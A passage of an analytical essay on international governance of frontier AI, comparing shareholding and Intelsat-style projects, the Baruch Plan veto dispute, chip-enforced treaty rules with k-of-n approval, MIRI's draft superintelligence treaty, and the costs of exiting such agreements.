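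Bostrom defends the fairness of his model with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for world share ownership. An American state project would score 0.96 even if all Americans had an equal stake, because nearly 96 percent of people live elsewhere. The same method gives about 0.6 for the equity in the Intelsat-style plan, if each country's citizens share its stake equally and the countries outside the founding group hold the remaining third in proportion to population. So his comparison supports shareholding over an American state project, but not over the Intelsat-style plan. The comparison also covers only ownership, and the United States would make most of the Intelsat-style project's decisions whatever the others owned.

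Forethought objects that company structures were not designed to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might ignore the board, and even a loyal one would answer mainly to the largest shareholders. Forethought also expects the government to take over a company that became powerful enough, probably in a hurry and without consulting allies. Bostrom sees some protection in having two centres of power, since the company could refuse to build what the government wanted and the government could forbid what the company wanted.

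Other critics object to rewarding founders and early investors for creating a technology that may endanger everyone. He has answered that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, short of confiscation. Some also doubt that foreigners can rely on American promises. He replies that investors around the world still buy American assets, which suggests that they trust American property law even if they trust other American commitments less.

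Property law would protect a foreign shareholder's profits better than its access to the technology. In June 2026, according to Brookings, the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the order. Under such an order, a foreign government would keep its shares in the company, but its hospitals and ministries could not use the product. If it held 20 percent of the company in the example above, all in ordinary shares, it would have 10 percent of the votes. Even a unanimous shareholders' meeting could not overturn the order.

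## Who could change or block the rules of an agreement limiting AI

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put atomic energy under an international authority. The talks failed, partly over whether a great power could veto its own punishment. Governments that agreed to limit frontier AI would face the same question. If computer chips enforced the limits automatically, governments would also have to settle who could change the chips' rules.

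### The veto in the Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and search for secret ones. The United States would give up its bombs once this system was working. Baruch also demanded that permanent members of the Security Council not be able to use their veto to protect a state that broke the agreement.

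Most of the plan came from an earlier American report, written by a group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, that relied on warning more than punishment. The authority would spread its plants among many countries. If a state seized the plants on its territory, the others would know and would have plants of their own to respond with.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied five days after Baruch's speech. He wanted a treaty banning atomic weapons first, with existing bombs destroyed within three months, and he rejected any change to the veto. The Soviet Union usually lost votes at the UN, so without a veto it could expect a Western majority to decide whether it had broken the rules and how to punish it. The same majority would probably have run the authority, whose inspectors would have worked on Soviet territory while the Americans still had their bombs.

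In December the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto would not apply to inspectors' daily work. On 30 December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the commission could only make recommendations, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the plan.

Acheson later wrote that Baruch's words on punishment added nothing to the treaty and were almost certain to make the Soviet Union refuse it. Historians tend to blame the veto dispute less for the failure. Barton Bernstein argued in 1974 that neither government would take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) portrays Stalin as determined to have his own bomb. If they are right, dropping the veto demand would have removed an easy reason to refuse but probably would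 not have produced an agreement.

The veto also mattered less than it seemed because punishing a great power would have meant war under any voting rule. Baruch's clause would have made more difference to a small state allied with a permanent member. Other countries could realistically have punished such a state, and under the clause its ally could not have vetoed the punishment.

### Chips that enforce the rules

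Punishment matters less if members cannot easily break the rules. In *Part III* of a study for the research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a proposed AI chip with a built-in security processor. The processor could prove to other countries what the chip had been used for, or block certain computations, such as training a very large model that had not passed safety checks.

In the version that only provides proof, governments would have to respond to violations themselves. If the chip also enforced the rules, it would accept a rule change only if the required parties had approved it with digital signatures. There are two main ways to set up this approval. One is to name a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, and require all of them to sign. The other is to give many states votes and require a set number of votes, which Aarne and Petrie call "k of n".

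If an update needs 67 of 100 votes, opponents with 34 can block it, because only 66 remain. Aarne and Petrie calculate the blocking share as n − k, here 100 − 67 = 33, but that is one vote too few, since the other 67 could still pass the update. A state with 25 votes would need allies with another 9 to block an update. Without them, the others could write a rule that slowed down a type of chip or model used mainly in that state, or could pressure it to share its technology.

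Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major powers to insist on being approvers, or on having enough votes to block updates alone. With a threshold of 67 out of 100 votes, blocking alone takes 34, so at most two states could do it. If the United States and China had 34 each, they could pass anything together. Neither could pass anything without the other, even with everyone else's support, so the remaining 32 votes would never affect a result.

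Raising the threshold slightly, to 70 votes, would leave the two powers two votes short and let the other states block an update by voting together. States negotiating over such a system should therefore decide the threshold and the distribution of votes at the same time.

Weaker states have a reason to prefer a supermajority in which nobody has a veto. Under a system of approvers, the government most willing to take risks can stop everyone else from tightening the rules. A supermajority could restrain a leading AI developer that refused to accept a limit. It could also outvote a weaker state, but that state probably wouldn't have been an approver. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act jointly as one approver. They would share a veto but need their own rule for deciding when to use it.

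### What happens when the rules expire

Chips that never needed updates could keep following outdated rules, so Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of rules expire after a fixed period, such as three months. A chip without a new set would then stop working. A veto normally leaves things as they are, but here an approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next set of rules.

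To prevent this, some of the approvers could have the power to extend the old rules. The number required creates a trade-off, shown here for three approvers:

| Signatures needed for an extension | Refusals that would shut down the chips | Who could keep the old rules in force |
|---|---|---|
| One | All three | Any one approver |
| Two | Any two | Any two approvers |
| Three | Any one | All three together |

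If one signature is enough, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for some of its own data centres. If two are needed, two approvers could threaten a shutdown to win concessions from the third. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical ways to prevent secret extensions, such as serial numbers that stop an approver from signing two conflicting updates, but these need more research.

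Chips could instead fall back on a basic set of rules that still allows small computations and approved uses of existing models. A state that lost a vote could then keep its hospitals' AI running while refusing the new rules. Major powers would still dislike being unable to develop frontier AI, and early versions of the chips might not support this fallback.

Members could also agree that rules may only become looser. That would protect them from abusive restrictions later, but it would prevent them from responding to a newly discovered danger unless the first rules were already very strict.

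### The proposed superintelligence treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty in November 2025. MIRI thinks that building superintelligence with current methods would probably lead to catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence for legal purposes as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of an agreement that would prohibit superintelligence.

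The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some leading models from 2025 exceeded. This is a thousandth of the limit on outside training in Forethought's plan for a joint AGI project. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100 AI chips could do that much training in about a week, so a Brazilian university with a modest cluster might need both countries' approval.

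Members would also have to put larger groups of chips in monitored facilities and ban research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing AI systems, and the treaty would last indefinitely.

An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. The other parties could at most join some of its discussions. The council's decisions would require consensus, and either member could veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. In urgent cases, the head of that body could change the training limits for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change. The drafters say the council "emulates" the board of the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, but that board has 35 members and normally decides by majority.

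Under MIRI's draft, parties without a council seat would have no vote on amendments. The council must send them its proposals, but an amendment takes effect as soon as the council agrees. The drafters' commentary mentions "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require it. Japan or India could therefore join and later be bound by terms it had not accepted, and either could win a council seat only if both the United States and China agreed. By contrast, every party to the Council of Europe's AI convention must accept an amendment before it takes effect.

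### A veto on inspection, but not on force

Baruch wanted to stop a great power from blocking its own punishment, but MIRI's draft would let the United States and China block even an inspection. A challenge inspection, which checks a suspected secret site, requires the council's consensus, and so does a finding that a state broke the rules. No article excludes the accused state from the decision, so if China suspected a hidden American data centre, the United States could block the inspection.

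The draft agreement partly makes up for this by letting the two powers rely on their own intelligence agencies, with full access to the technical body's information. Any party with credible evidence that a state or group was trying to build superintelligence could also take "protective actions" against it, including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. Parties should normally try sanctions and other measures first, but they would not need a vote before using force.

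The council would review each action afterwards. Because the council needs consensus, an American or Chinese government that had ordered a strike could veto a finding that the strike was unjustified. A smaller party that ordered a strike would have no such protection. Parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets the treaty's conditions, but the attacker and its target might disagree about whether the action met them.

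Acheson's objection applies to this arrangement too, because leaving out the vote does not make the threat of force easier to carry out. That threat could deter a small state, but a strike on American or Chinese data centres could start a war between nuclear powers.

### Joining the treaty

The draft has no article explaining how a state joins. It relies on incentives to join, mainly access to chips. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other, while sales to outsiders would normally be refused. Selling chipmaking machines would need the council's consensus even between members, partly because the buyer might build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

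Belfield (2024) proposed a milder version of this bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. States could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. This could work because few companies make the necessary equipment. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each controlled good used in nuclear programmes.

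China would not accept Taiwan as a state party, although the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, by the estimate of Scher and colleagues. They suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and admit inspectors, as it does for its nuclear facilities. Taiwan would then follow the rules without having a say in them, despite having more leverage over the chip supply than almost any member.

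Many governments would probably see the plan as a seizure of power, especially if they did not believe superintelligence was close. Two states would approve other countries' research, rewrite the treaty and decide who could buy chips. Winning support in Washington could also be hard. The drafters accept that the United States would give up its lead, and if China proposed the plan, American politicians could call it a trick to slow their companies.

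They answer that doing nothing could concentrate power far more, because perhaps one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They also argue that a small council can act quickly, and that an agreement must reflect the power of the two leading AI states. This is a reasonable case for giving each of the two a veto, but it does not explain why other members should have no vote on amendments, which, unlike an urgent inspection, could wait a few weeks.

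The drafters acknowledge that neither government is currently willing to sign. They expect that to change if leaders come to fear extinction, and they propose starting with hotlines, shared information and advance notice of large training runs.

### Leaving with a dangerous capability

A member could leave MIRI's agreement with 12 months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The wording follows the NPT, the nuclear treaty that North Korea gave notice of leaving in 1993, but the consequences of leaving would be much harsher. During the year, the departing state would have to place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it could still face military action if it tried to build superintelligence.

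These terms would be much less effective against a council member. The draft does not suspend a departing member's veto during the notice period, so the United States could leave while blocking every arrangement for handing over its chips. If China left while the council still had two members, the United States would be the only member left and could amend the treaty alone.

Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let each of the two strongest members permanently disable the other's chips, or data centres located in third countries. Their draft leaves out these safeguards, although they would restrain those two members more than a promise to cooperate would.

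The designs differ mainly in what a departing state could keep:

| Design | What the departing state has | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Any plants it seizes on its territory | Punish it without a veto |
| NPT | Its facilities and materials | Apply pressure, including through the Security Council |
| Chips that only provide proof | Chips it can use freely | Drop their own limits at once |
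| Chips that enforce rules | Chips still bound by the rules | Respond while it builds unrestricted ones |
| Belfield's chip agreement | Chips it has already imported | Stop selling it more |
| MIRI's treaty | No large clusters, if it complies | Impose sanctions, sabotage its systems or use force |

Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement based on proof alone may be more stable than one enforced by chips, because a state that secretly learned to bypass the chips' restrictions could get far ahead while everyone else's chips still obeyed them. That state could also refuse to sign an update that would release the others. If one side broke an agreement based on proof alone, the other could respond immediately, which would reduce the advantage of moving first, though both would then be in an unrestricted race. Chips that enforce rules still seem to offer the most protection in one respect, because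 a government could not free itself simply by announcing its withdrawal.

### Does costly exit keep members in or keep them out?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rivals to estimate when a state would stay. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and treat losing the race as worth nothing, the same as a catastrophe. The expected value of breaking the agreement is then

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning

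If winning is worth 1.5 and the race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, a state with a 70 percent chance of winning can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.945, from racing. That is less than cooperation is worth, so the state should stay in the agreement. With an 80 percent chance of winning, it can expect 1.08, so a leading state that confident would refuse to join on equal terms. The weaker side could try to persuade it with concessions that made cooperation worth more than 1.08.

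The result depends on how the model values losing. Aarne and Petrie admit that a state would probably prefer defeat by a rival to extinction. If surviving as the loser were worth 0.3, the state with a 70 percent chance of winning would gain another 0.081 from racing. That would raise its total to 1.026, and it would break the agreement. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what influences the choice than for predicting it.

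Making a treaty harder to leave discourages withdrawal, but it can also discourage states from joining. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer argued in 2005 that exit clauses work partly as insurance. States are more willing to accept a treaty if they can leave when it turns out badly, but if leaving is too easy, opportunistic withdrawals become more likely.

Suppose a state would gain 10 from an agreement if the other members behave well and lose 20 if they abuse their power, and it thinks abuse has a 40 percent chance. If it can leave without loss, it would do so in response to abuse, so it expects to gain 0.6 × 10, or 6, from joining. If leaving would mean a loss of 30, it would stay and suffer the abuse. Joining would then be worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so the state would rather stay out. A state that put the chance of abuse at 20 percent would still expect to gain 4.

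A treaty that is hard to leave thus discourages the states that trust the others least from joining. MIRI's treaty counters this by also penalizing states that stay out. If losing access to chips makes staying out worth −5, even the distrustful state will join an agreement it values at −2. The agreement then has a member that expects to lose from it and has a strong incentive to look for ways around the rules. Giving that state a vote on amendments might lower its estimate of the chance of abuse, and would burden the others less than monitoring an unwilling member.

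Staying out of the agreement would not protect a country's existing data centres. The draft allows only members to own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them. A country that never joined would not have accepted that rule, so members would have to impose it through pressure or force. A country that joined and then left would already have promised to give up its large clusters, and it would be easier to disarm because inspectors would know where those clusters were.

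The same terms would do little to constrain the United States, which designs most of the world's AI chips, or China, which is building its own chip industry. Other members could not easily cut off either country's chip supply or force it to surrender its data centres. Each would stay in the agreement mainly because it feared what the other would do if the agreement ended.
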